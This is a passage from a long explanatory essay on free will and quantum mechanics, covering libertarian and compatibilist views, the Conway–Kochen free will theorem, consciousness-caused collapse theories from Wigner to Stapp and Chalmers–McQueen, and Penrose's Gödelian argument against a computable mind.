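Suppose that in 700 replays Alice happens to remember a lie that once hurt a friend, and she tells the truth in those replays and lies in the rest. Her own values explain why the memory leads her to tell the truth, so the device that flashes "truth" is no longer a fair comparison. Chance determines only what she has to think about, as it does in ordinary life when an overheard remark changes someone's mind.

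But this only moves the luck to an earlier point. Once the last thought has arrived, Alice can decide in only one way, and she did not choose which thoughts arrived. This will not satisfy a libertarian who wants her to have been able to decide otherwise at the moment of choice. Balaguer sees serious problems with models of this kind, and notes that Dennett and Mele developed theirs without endorsing them. McCall and Lowe instead place the indeterminacy in the weighing of reasons. They accept that Jane would weigh her reasons slightly differently if her deliberation were rerun, but maintain that the weighing is rational and entirely under her control. That claim needs an argument, because van Inwagen's question about the choice applies equally to the weights.

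### The agent as a cause

Other libertarians reply that the person causes a free choice. In ordinary causation, one event causes another, as when a spark starts a fire. In agent causation, Jane herself, rather than any event inside her, makes the pulse go left. If she could also have made it go right, the outcome was up to her.

Agent causation, if it exists, answers the luck objection directly. Critics ask whether it was up to Jane that she caused one outcome and not the other. Defenders say it was, because in causing her decision she also caused herself to cause it, and so on without end. Critics also ask what "Jane caused it" adds to "it happened". Defenders answer that nobody can say what ordinary causation adds to one event following another, either. Van Inwagen admits he does not understand agent causation and considers it a mystery introduced to explain another mystery.

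He also thinks that the replay case can be run again with agent causation included, as Speaks (2009) explains in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*. If Alice causes one brain event in some replays and a different one in others, her next choice seems random, so adding her as a cause does not seem to help. A defender can answer that the replays show only that she uses the same power differently in different replays. This answer is consistent, but it assumes the power that the critic wanted explained.

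The philosopher Carl Ginet explains free action without relying on causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, he holds that a basic action is marked by a feeling of directly producing it. But a person could presumably have that feeling about an event they did not control.

### What the brain would have to do

These views place the indeterminacy in different parts of the brain and at different times.

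| View | Where chance must enter | When | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane | The networks behind the two competing efforts | During the struggle, until one effort wins | Inner conflict makes the outcome sensitive to noise |
| Balaguer | The neural event that is the decision | At the moment of choice | No unconscious influence tilts the odds |
| Two-stage models | The processes that bring thoughts to mind | During deliberation, before the choice | The later selection is reliable |
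| Agent causation | The brain event that starts the action | At the moment of choice | The person, and no earlier event, settles it |

Two-stage models make the weakest assumptions about the brain. A stray spike could plausibly help bring one memory to mind rather than another, and the reliable stage that follows could use averaging, which makes it hard for one spike to change a decision. Kane's theory requires noise to matter in the decision itself, which is most plausible if the two networks are almost evenly matched. According to Doyle, the noise can be both quantum and thermal. But thermal noise helps a libertarian only if the molecular motions behind it are themselves undetermined.

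Balaguer's condition would be the hardest to check. A decision involves many neurons and takes time, so it may be unclear whether a vesicle that opens a few hundredths of a second before the decision ends is part of it or one of its causes. An experimenter would also have to rule out every unconscious influence on the odds. Under agent causation, a person's power would either leave the probabilities as physics predicts, and so be undetectable, or change them and conflict with the Born rule.

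### Freedom without indeterminacy

Compatibilists think all this effort is unnecessary. In the simplest version of their view, an option is open to someone who would carry it out if they chose to. The judge was free to raise his hand, because nothing would have stopped him. A prisoner in a locked cell is not free to leave, because he would still be there even if he chose to go. This sense of "open" fits how people use rewards and punishments, which work by changing choices. It makes sense to threaten thieves with prison because the threat can change whether they choose to steal. Threats are pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on choice, as with the effects of gravity.

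A well-known flaw in the simple version is that someone with a paralysing fear of dogs might be able to stroke one if they chose to, yet be unable to choose to. Many compatibilists therefore add conditions on how the choice comes about, for example that the person can recognise and respond to reasons, or that they endorse the desire they act on. All these conditions can hold in a deterministic brain.

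Compatibilists must also say where the consequence argument goes wrong. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis argued that "could have made L false" has two meanings. It can mean that the judge was able to do something that would have required an actual law to fail, perhaps through a tiny deviation in his brain a moment earlier, or that he was able to do something that would itself have broken a law or caused one to fail. Raising his hand would have been an act of the first kind only, so compatibilists can accept that he was able to do it without giving him the power to break laws. Van Inwagen replies that any compatibilist must deny a principle that seems beyond dispute, though he concedes that other principles that seemed so, such as the simple addition of velocities, have turned out to be false.

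Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. For example, a hidden controller might be ready to force a man to vote a certain way, but never step in because the man votes that way for his own reasons. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still holds that nobody is to blame for anything unless they were at some time able to act otherwise. If a cat starves because a neighbour broke a promise to feed it, the neighbour is at fault only if he ought to have fed it, and he ought to have fed it only if he was able to. A compatibilist can accept every step and add that the neighbour was able to feed the cat, in the ordinary sense that he would have done so if he had chosen to.

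Chance can even look like a defect from this point of view. If Alice is honest and has every reason to tell the truth, the 300 replays in which she lies are failures to act on her own values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), treats the question of whether the laws are probabilistic as a dispute within compatibilism. He is more concerned with prediction, and doubts that Alice could be free if a machine correctly predicted all her future choices.

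Van Inwagen reports a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 59.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 13.7 per cent libertarianism and 12.3 per cent the view that there is no free will. He warns that respondents may have meant different things by these terms.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved a result in 2006 whose name suggests that physics has settled the matter. The stronger version by Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, rests on three assumptions about spin-1 particles, whose squared spin in any direction always measures 0 or 1:

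- **SPIN:** measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0.
- **TWIN:** two such particles can be prepared so that they give the same answer whenever experimenters measure them in the same direction.
- **MIN:** two experimenters, too far apart for light to pass between them in time, choose their directions freely, and neither particle's response depends on the other experimenter's choice.

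"Free" here means only that nothing earlier determines the choice. If the experimenters' choices are free in this sense, so are the particles' responses. If the past determined the responses, one particle would have a fixed answer for each of 33 particular directions. Its twin would have to give matching answers, so every perpendicular set of three would contain two 1s and one 0. No assignment of 0s and 1s to those 33 directions meets that condition.

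The theorem therefore assumes undetermined human choices and can't be used to prove that they exist. Cator and Landsman (2014), in *Constraints on determinism*, point out that assuming determinism for the particles but not for the experimenters is almost circular. They replace free choice with the assumption that the measurement settings can vary independently of the particles' state. Conway and Kochen allow a computer with a pseudo-random number generator to choose the settings, as long as the particles' behaviour does not depend on its program.

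Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, show that the free will theorem excludes only deterministic theories that satisfy all three of its assumptions, and that physicists already knew this from Bell's work. They also refute Conway and Kochen's claim that adding randomness to a theory cannot help, by constructing random models that meet every condition. Bohmian mechanics remains possible because it violates MIN, one of those assumptions.

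Conway and Kochen suggest that the freedom of particles ultimately explains our own, and they deny that either is mere randomness. But they admit that nobody yet understands the connection. A particle whose response is undetermined has no reasons and makes no effort, so its "freedom" adds nothing to what Alice already had in the thousand replays.

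## Could the mind steer or cause collapse?

A libertarian might hope that the mind decides how some quantum events turn out, since people, unlike particles, have reasons. Suppose that Alice will tell the truth if a pulse in her brain goes left, that the Born rule gives this a probability of 0.7, and that her mind influences the pulse. If she still tells the truth in 70 per cent of many such decisions, they follow the pattern that chance alone would produce, and it is unclear what her mind added. If the frequency changes, say to 80 per cent, quantum theory's prediction is wrong.

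Existing evidence does not strictly rule out the mind changing quantum probabilities. Physicists have confirmed the Born rule in simple systems such as atoms and photons, which they can prepare repeatedly in the same state. Nobody can do that with a brain, or calculate the odds of a decision from its molecules. Even if someone could reset a brain exactly, it would take nearly 20,000 repetitions to distinguish a 71 per cent chance of a given choice from a 70 per cent chance with confidence. But brains are made of the same kinds of particles as everything else, so anyone who thinks the rule fails only in brains needs positive evidence.

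### Free choices that match the odds

Pereboom uses this dilemma to object to agent causation. He grants that the view is coherent but thinks that physics makes it improbable. If a million people faced a decision like Alice's and only chance were at work, the share who told the truth would almost certainly fall between 69.8 and 70.2 per cent. If each person instead decided by a power of their own, nothing would require the share to fall in that range. Pereboom says it would be a "wild coincidence" if free choices always matched the physical odds so closely.

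*Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) accepts this argument for deterministic laws but rejects it for statistical ones, the kind quantum mechanics provides. Taggart (2020) goes further in *A Response to the Problem of Wild Coincidences*, arguing that current evidence does not make agent causation unlikely even if laws with fixed long-run frequencies govern every event and agents can overrule the normal laws.

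Another reply is that the odds change, because telling the truth today may make Alice more honest tomorrow. Changing odds make the frequencies harder to check, but the coincidence remains. Even if physics assigns a new probability to each decision, it still predicts roughly how many of a million decisions will go each way.

It seems more promising to say that the 0.7 measures how strongly Alice's reasons incline her to tell the truth. Her reasons are embodied in her brain, so a calculation from her brain state would reflect them, and the match would be no accident. But then she settles only the individual cases without changing the odds, and the luck objection applies to each case.

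### From von Neumann to Wigner

A different idea is that the mind makes collapse happen, whether or not it affects the result. This idea grew out of a puzzle about where in a measurement collapse occurs. A chain of causes leads from the ammonia molecule to a pointer, then to the observer's eye and brain. As Okon and Sebastián note in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1932 that the mathematics of quantum theory allows collapse at any point in this chain.

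Von Neumann did not clearly state that consciousness causes collapse, though writers often credit him with this view. The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen (2021) point out in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* that he called the boundary largely arbitrary and never clearly identified measurement with conscious perception. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer went further in 1939, arguing that a person knows their own state by introspection and so needs no further device to measure it, which would end the chain. On the usual reading, they held that no new wavefunction arises without the observer's consciousness.

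Eugene Wigner gave the best-known argument in 1961. He imagined a friend checking the ammonia molecule while he waited outside. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend too, linearity leaves molecule and friend in a superposition of "up, friend saw up" and "down, friend saw down" until Wigner asks for the result. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that the friend had been in "suspended animation" before answering. He concluded that the equations cannot be linear for conscious beings. But in passages that Laussy reproduces on the web page *Wigner61a*, Wigner writes that earlier speculations of this kind had turned out to be wrong or unprovable, and that he would not be greatly surprised if the same happened to his own.

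Wigner later gave the idea up. The physicist Dieter Zeh, a pioneer of decoherence, reports in *The role of the observer in the Everett interpretation* (2012) that Wigner dropped his proposal when he learned of what physicists now call decoherence. In *John Bell's Varying Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Zeh recalls that Wigner helped him publish his first paper on it in 1970. By about 1978 Wigner was looking for a different equation. Brandt (2004), in *Deconstructing Wigner's Density Matrix Concerning the Mind-Body Question*, quotes a letter in which Wigner says he is inclined to modify his ideas on nonlinearity and will propose a linear but non-deterministic equation instead.

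Decoherence matters here because Wigner treated his friend as an isolated system, which no person is. In *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations of Quantum Theory*, Primas and Esfeld (1997) similarly criticize his work in general for relying on a form of the theory that is valid only for strictly closed systems. In his 1961 essay, Wigner multiplied an interference term by cos δ without explaining δ. Brandt suggests that cos δ is the overlap between the friend's two possible states. For the ammonia molecule, the term would be 0.48 cos δ. A person who has seen "up" differs from one who has seen "down" in so many particles that the overlap, and therefore the interference, vanishes almost at once.

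This removes much of the reason for singling out minds, though it does not refute Wigner, since decoherence is not collapse. Brandt notes that the same thing would happen if a sufficiently complex automaton replaced the friend, whether or not it was conscious.

### Stapp's repeated question

Henry Stapp's theory, which he developed from the 1990s onwards, leaves the Born rule alone and gives the mind a say in what is measured and when. The textbook rules do not settle either of these. Stapp (2008), in *A Model of the Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Connections*, describes a cycle with three steps:

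1. Between observations, the brain follows the Schrödinger equation, and its state spreads over many alternatives. In some of them a person carries on with a plan, and in others the plan lapses.
2. The person poses a yes-or-no question to the brain, in effect "Is the pattern of activity for this plan present?"
3. Nature answers at random, with the odds that the Born rule gives. If the answer is yes, the brain is left in the pattern for the plan, and the cycle starts again.

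In Stapp's earlier accounts, the mind chooses the question freely. In the 2008 version, the brain mechanically produces the question most likely to get a yes, and experience can affect only whether and when the person asks it. Someone who makes a mental effort asks more often, which leads to the quantum Zeno effect.

The ammonia molecule can illustrate it. An isolated molecule that starts as up does not stay up, but turns gradually into down and then back again. Let T be the time that the first change takes. The amplitude for up falls as cos(πt/2T), so a single check at time T is certain to find the molecule down. Now suppose that someone checks it n times, at intervals of T/n. The first check finds it up with probability cos²(π/2n). If it does, the molecule is fully up again and the change has to start from the beginning. The probability that all n checks find it up is therefore

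[cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ

For n = 10 this is about 0.78, and for n = 100 about 0.98. The probability of a change in a short interval is proportional to the square of the interval's length. Halving the interval cuts the probability of a change at each check to a quarter but doubles the number of checks, so the total probability falls by half.

Stapp thinks that attention does the same for a plan of action. If a person keeps asking whether the pattern for raising an arm is present, the pattern persists long enough for the arm to rise. Each answer obeys the Born rule, yet the person has affected what happens. This avoids the dilemma only if the questions come from outside ordinary physics. A physicist who treated the brain and its surroundings as one physical system, with no mind choosing when to measure, would predict that the plan lapses at the usual rate. If Stapp is right, that prediction would fail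 over many trials because the plan would persist more often than predicted.

Critics also object to the psychology and biology. Bourget argues in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* (2004) that if free will worked through the Zeno effect, weakness of will would be everywhere. Donald points out in *On the Work of Henry P. Stapp* that physicists need to build an apparatus to observe the effect in a laboratory, and argues that Stapp should say what corresponds to the apparatus in the brain.

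### Noise that attention cannot slow

The main physical objection is that decoherence destroys the quantum Zeno effect. In *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain*, Georgiev (2014) simulated an electron in the voltage sensor of an ion channel with three positions (A, B and C). Left alone, the electron tunnels from A to C and back. When the simulated mind checked its position eight times per crossing, each check had a 93 per cent chance of finding it still in A. In one run, the electron stayed in A for 19 checks before jumping to B.

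Georgiev then added an environment that disturbs the electron by measuring its energy. An electron with a definite energy has no definite position. Even though the mind was checking the electron's position continuously, an electron that started in A had a 3/8 probability of being there after one decoherence time, with 1/4 for B and 3/8 for C. It kept jumping at random from then on, and its chance of staying in A for 24 decoherence times was less than one in a billion. If Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a firing neuron is even roughly right, the mind could not hold a plan in place this way for long enough to matter.

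Stapp had anticipated the general objection in a 2000 paper with the same title as Tegmark's. He argued that the Zeno effect does not depend on interference, so it survives when decoherence has turned the brain's state into a mixture. Elsewhere he called the Zeno effect itself a decoherence effect. In reply to an earlier paper by Georgiev, he argued that a two-state system is too simple to represent a brain, that the calculation left out collapse, and that the mind need not slow decoherence to hold a plan in place.

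Stapp is right that one can put a question to a mixture, but whether repeating the question preserves a plan depends on how the plan gets lost. Repeated questions slow a smooth quantum change because such a change starts very slowly. Random disturbance from jostling molecules builds up in direct proportion to time, so halving the interval between questions halves the risk in each interval but doubles the number of intervals, and the total risk stays about the same. If noise has a 20 per cent chance of disrupting a plan within a second, it has about the same chance whether the person asks ten times in that second or a thousand.

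The environment might instead measure what the mind asks about. It would then already hold the plan in place, and as Georgiev notes, the mind's questions would be redundant.

Georgiev supports the simulation with a theorem that measurements of this kind can never reduce the entropy of a system of any size. Entropy here measures how mixed the system's state is when averaged over all possible results. Because of this averaging, adding collapse makes no difference to the overall odds. Georgiev compares Stapp's appeal to collapse to recommending lottery tickets on the ground that anyone who wins the jackpot is certain to be rich. The theorem is sound, but the argument about noise is stronger, because the theorem also applies to the measurements that held the isolated electron in place and so cannot exclude the Zeno effect by itself.

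In a 2008 paper, Stapp uses a worked example to argue that the effect is robust. He models a brain rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, which neuroscientists have linked to conscious intention, as an oscillator that gradually loses its energy to a second oscillator. The person repeatedly asks whether the first oscillator is still close to its expected path. By Stapp's formula, if the person asks 10,000 times in the period over which the energy would otherwise drain away completely, the rhythm has a nearly 99 per cent probability of staying on course. Stapp adds that the rhythms in separate brain regions are parts of one joint state, not rival terms in a superposition, so the usual decoherence between distant places does not arise.

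This example has two problems. The second oscillator takes up energy smoothly, whereas a warm brain is full of random disturbance. The question is also very coarse, because it covers a region about 10,000 times as wide as the oscillator's wave packet, the small area over which its state is spread. A yes would barely change a packet inside that region, and the packet would keep drifting until it left. Stapp's calculation treats each yes as a fresh start, which would require far more precise or far more frequent questions.

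### Why a mind that is never in superposition could never wake up

Chalmers and McQueen set out to formulate exact laws by which consciousness could cause collapse, whereas in Orch-OR collapse produces experience. They do not endorse the idea that consciousness causes collapse, which had lacked such laws, and both have considerable sympathy with many-worlds. But they think people have dismissed the idea for poor reasons. Physicists tend to reject it because it seems to require a non-physical mind, while philosophers tend to reject non-physical minds because physics seems to leave nothing for them to do. If consciousness could cause collapse, a non-physical mind would have something to do, so neither objection counts against holding both views together. The idea also does not strictly require a non-physical mind, since consciousness could be a complex physical property that triggers collapse.

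The simplest law, following Wigner, is that conscious states can never be in superposition. Whenever the Schrödinger equation was about to put a person into a superposition of seeing up and seeing down, the person and everything correlated with them would collapse to one alternative. Chalmers and McQueen show that this fails because the law would act like a measurement that never stops. In the formula for the ammonia molecule, the probability of no change approaches 1 as n grows without limit. A brain can't get from an unconscious state to a conscious one without passing through superpositions of the two, so a sleeper could never wake up. For the same reason, consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

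To fix this, Chalmers and McQueen let conscious states enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They borrow the mathematics from continuous spontaneous localization, a collapse theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a gambling game. Suppose two gamblers have 36 and 64 dollars and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. The first wins 36 per cent of the time. Similarly, the weights of the two alternatives in a superposition fluctuate at random until one reaches 1 and the other 0, with the probabilities that the Born rule requires. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, collapse is faster the more the two conscious states differ. Consciousness could then have begun when a rare collapse produced a conscious state, after many others had returned the universe to an unconscious one.

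Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, to specify which states are conscious and how much they differ. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ, that measures how far the system's power to affect its own states exceeds that of its parts taken separately. A person who sees a green screen may have the same Φ as one who sees a blue screen, so if Φ alone triggered collapse, a superposition of the two experiences might never collapse. Chalmers and McQueen therefore use the theory's "Q-shape", a mathematical description of how the information is organised, which is supposed to determine what the experience is like. They also note that the theory faces serious objections and that another precise theory of consciousness could replace it.

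A drawback of the repair is that it requires brief or faint superpositions of experience, and it is hard to say what these would be like. Double vision is a poor analogy, because someone with double vision reports two objects, whereas someone in a superposition would report one or the other. Chalmers and McQueen think a superposition might be an unfamiliar kind of experience that nobody could notice or report. Accepting such states abandons Wigner's original motive, which was that they are absurd.

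### Tests on quantum computers and on people

One advantage of the theory is that experiments could count against it. If superpositions of conscious states collapse quickly, a system with the right structure should not show the interference that standard quantum mechanics predicts. The smallest such system in integrated information theory has just two units, each of which copies the other's state at every step. The state with one unit on and the other off has the same Φ as the state with both off, but a different Q-shape. Chalmers and McQueen propose using a quantum computer to put the pair into a superposition of these two states. Interference would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and rapid collapse.

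A 2016 experiment came close to testing this. Physicists built a quantum gate that could be in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone. However, the two bits did not influence each other in both directions, so the pair probably had no Φ. Trapped ions with feedback between them might provide a better test.

Chalmers and McQueen expect ever larger systems to show interference, and say it would be foolhardy to bet against this. If they do, a defender could raise the amount of Φ that consciousness requires, propose that collapse happens more slowly, or adopt another theory of consciousness. The experiments therefore test particular combinations of claims, and no single result on a small system would refute the general idea that consciousness causes collapse.

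The decisive experiment would put an isolated human being into a superposition of two conscious states and look for interference between them. Interference would show that human consciousness does not cause rapid collapse. Its absence could be due to collapse or equally to decoherence from imperfect isolation, and nobody knows how to isolate a living brain well enough to tell which. A detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer would be easier to isolate, but it would miss any effect that depends on biology. Collapses caused by consciousness should also release a little heat, which limits how frequent and violent they can be.

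The theory does not need long-lived superpositions in neurons, because the alternatives can decohere long before consciousness selects one of them. If a person is torn between raising the left hand and the right, the brain enters a superposition of the two experiences of choosing. The superposition collapses to one experience, and the corresponding hand goes up.

Consciousness would then help cause the action, but the Born rule would still set the odds. An ordinary computer with a pseudo-random number generator could produce the same patterns of behaviour. Chalmers and McQueen concede most of this but reply that consciousness would still be the actual cause in our world, even if something else could have played the same role. They leave the question of free will open. They also mention a version in which perceptions obey the Born rule but the experience of acting favours intelligent choices.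 This is the only version in which consciousness would make a sensible action more likely than chance does, but they do not find it especially attractive because it gives up the simplicity of the quantum rules.

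## Why did Penrose think that conscious understanding needs new physics?

Penrose reached his view of consciousness through mathematical logic. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that mathematicians can know truths that no algorithm could deliver. If that knowledge comes from the brain, the brain must contain a physical process that no computer can simulate. Penrose thinks that the established laws of physics contain no such process and that the missing one is wavefunction collapse. The philosopher John Lucas had already used the theorem to argue against a mechanical mind in 1961. In a reply to reviewers of *Shadows*, Penrose (1996) recalls that he first drew his conclusion as a graduate student in the early 1950s, after sitting in on a logic course.

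### What Gödel proved

Some computations stop and others run for ever. A program that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never stop, which is easy to prove because two even numbers always add up to an even number. Other cases are much harder to prove, so it would be useful to have a program that could certify that a computation never stops.

Suppose that someone writes such a program, A, which takes two numbers, q and n. A is sound, which means that it stops only if program number q never stops on input n. Running A with n as both numbers requires only one input, so this is a program with a number, k, in the list of all programs. Running A on k and k is therefore the same computation as running program k on input k. If this computation stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, which is a contradiction. We have therefore proved that the computation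 never stops, but A can't certify this.

Penrose uses this version of the theorem, and the logician Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, finds nothing wrong with it. Kurt Gödel's original of 1931 concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check every proof. His first incompleteness theorem shows that if a formal system F includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. Gödel constructed one such truth, G(F), which amounts to the claim that F cannot prove G(F). G(F) is also equivalent to the claim that F is consistent, so F cannot prove its own consistency. Stronger axioms can make G(F) provable, but the enlarged system then has a Gödel sentence of its own.

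### From the theorem to the mind

Penrose's basic argument treats algorithms and formal systems as interchangeable, since a machine can list all the theorems of a formal system. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm F captures everything that mathematicians can know to be true about which computations never stop.
2. Mathematicians know that F is sound, because F contains only their own methods of proof and they can see that those methods are valid.
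3. If F is sound, G(F) is true, but F cannot produce it.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they know that G(F) is true.
5. They therefore know something that F does not capture, which contradicts step 1.
6. So no algorithm captures what mathematicians can know.

The "mathematicians" here are idealised. They have unlimited time and paper, and they correct their mistakes.

Most critics attack step 2. Without it, mathematicians know only that *if* F is sound, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against a forerunner of the argument. Penrose replies that F would consist of axioms and rules simple enough for people to recognise as valid. But Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F might simulate an entire brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the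 rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid. Mathematicians could then be equivalent to a sound F without anyone being able to see that F was sound.

Penrose concedes that this is logically possible, since he concludes only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". He finds it far-fetched, however, because it would mean that mathematicians are blindly following rules they cannot fathom when they think they are following ideas. He also doubts that evolution could have produced such an algorithm. It would have to settle questions that standard set theory cannot, and settling them was of no use to our ancestors, so he thinks natural selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. This is a good reason to doubt that people are born with a specialised theorem-proving program,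 but no reason to think that the general capacity is non-computable, which is the point in dispute.

His reply about artificial mathematicians is more ingenious. He argued that even if nobody could understand a mathematical robot's finished program, its builders would know the procedures that produced it and could, in principle, work out from them which formal system the robot was equivalent to. But the builders could know all this without knowing that everything the robot will ever prove is true.

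Another objection to step 2 is that mathematicians make mistakes. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system for the foundations of arithmetic that turned out to be inconsistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes people's inability to be certain that their own reasoning is sound as a core objection to Penrose. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors against an ideal standard, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse too. This is a fair answer to objections that rest on careless errors. But it doesn't show that mathematicians know with certainty that their reasoning is reliable, as step 2 requires, because science only needs that reasoning to be reliable.

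Feferman found errors in how Penrose used the word "sound". In some passages of *Shadows*, a system is sound if everything it proves about which computations never stop is true, which is equivalent to being consistent. In others, every statement of arithmetic it proves must be true, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, take ordinary arithmetic and add the false axiom "ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system is consistent, because ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but it is not sound in the stronger sense. Penrose had also claimed that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always leaves it consistent, but in this example it produces a contradiction.

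These mistakes affect the wording of steps 2 and 3, but Feferman does not think they undermine the conclusion by themselves. Penrose accepted the corrections and replied that he needs only the weaker kind of soundness. Feferman's philosophical objection is that people can have good grounds for trusting a formal system without the grasp of its subject matter that Penrose considers essential. For example, logicians can sometimes show that a system is consistent provided that a simpler, more trustworthy one is. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does not strengthen that belief.

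### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. If the mind is equivalent to a machine that proves only truths, then by the incompleteness theorem there is a truth that the machine cannot prove. The mind cannot prove it either, and it cannot prove the opposite, which is false. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, but he did not think he could prove it.

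Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, examines this reasoning in a formal system called EAT, which has separate symbols for what a machine can prove, what an ideal human mind can prove, and what is true. The assumptions are generous to Penrose. The ideal mind knows every truth of logic, can draw every consequence of what it knows, never errs, and knows that it knows what it knows. Gödel's either-or is a theorem of EAT. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson established which stronger claims are compatible with it:

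| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| The ideal mind is equivalent to some machine | Yes |
| The ideal mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine | Yes |
| There is a particular machine to which the ideal mind knows it is equivalent | No |

The difference between the last two rows is like the difference between knowing that some ticket will win a lottery and knowing which one. Penrose's basic argument excludes only the claim in the last row, but he needs to exclude the first. The first claim is compatible with EAT, so nobody can refute it from EAT's assumptions.

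Koellner also considers the reply that an ideal mind could tell whether any given system is consistent. His example is ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. A mind that could judge the consistency of every system could also decide whether any given computation ever stops. No algorithm can do that, so anyone who assumes that the mind has this ability has assumed the conclusion.

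### The 1994 version

*Shadows* contains another argument, which avoids the need to inspect F. Chalmers thinks that it is much better than the basic one and that most reviewers missed it. In it, a mathematician reasons in the first person:

1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures every method of proof available to human beings.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F", which is true on this supposition, I get a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
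3. Its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just established G(F′), using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains both.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers objects to the claim in step 2 that the mathematician knows her own methods to be sound. Adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, he shows that this claim leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about algorithms. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", where believing something means being unassailably certain of it. If the mathematician believed S, she could tell that she believed it. She would then be certain both that she believed S and that she did not. So if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. Suppose she is also certain that they are consistent. She can then conclude that she does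 not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

Chalmers infers that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. The contradiction in step 6 comes from assuming that we can be certain of our own soundness, so it doesn't show that the mathematician isn't an algorithm. We may well be sound, but we can't be unassailably certain of it.

Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the beliefs are only about which computations never stop. He imagines a reasoner who correctly answers every such question and makes no other judgments. This reasoner can consistently trust its own answers. Because it is not a computer, "I do not believe S" is not a claim about whether a computation stops, so the reasoner never has to judge S.

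The reply shows that a non-computable mind could be certain of its own soundness without paradox. For a computer, however, S *is* a claim about a computation, namely that the program will run for ever without producing S, so the restriction does not remove the paradox. A consistent computer that could reason about itself in this way could not be completely certain of its own soundness. To show that people are different, Penrose would need evidence that they have such certainty, and mathematicians' ordinary confidence in their proofs falls short of it.

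Logicians have also tried to make the 1994 argument exact, which is hard because it applies the notions of truth and provability to sentences that involve those same notions. The liar paradox ("This sentence is false") arises in the same way. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formulates the argument in DTK, a system designed to handle such sentences. The argument is invalid there, and DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's either-or. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two disputed steps by restricting them to statements of arithmetic, but grants that the argument remains partly inconclusive. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory permits a straightforward version of the argument. A less direct version works in one theory, but only because of a feature that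 the paper calls pathological.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions whether machines have the limitation that these arguments rely on. It accepts that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove the sentence Gödel used to express consistency, but argues that this sentence demands more than consistency does. It claims that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. If this is right, it weakens the claim that people can recognise the consistency of their methods but machines cannot. Penrose could still ask how people know that the Gödel sentence is true, since arithmetic cannot prove it.

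### From mathematics to collapse

Even if mathematical understanding were non-computable, it would not follow that physics is non-computable. Gödel thought the brain was to all appearances a finite machine, so if the mind surpassed every machine, it could not be reduced to the brain. Penrose instead attributes the mind to the brain and rejects the assumption that all physics is computable.

Penrose arrives at collapse by ruling out the rest of known physics as a source of non-computable behavior. In his view, the established laws are computable, meaning that a computer with enough time could calculate the path of a planet or the evolution of a wavefunction as accurately as anyone wished. Random collapse would not help, since a computer can use randomness too. But physicists have no agreed law of collapse, so a new law could be non-computable. Penrose argues that physics needs a new theory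 of collapse anyway, to solve the measurement problem. He expects that theory to come from uniting quantum theory with gravity. It would agree with present theory in nearly all observations but differ from it as deeply as Einstein's account of gravity differs from Newton's. The non-computable part would be which outcome occurs, though he calls his reasons for expecting this "far from conclusive".

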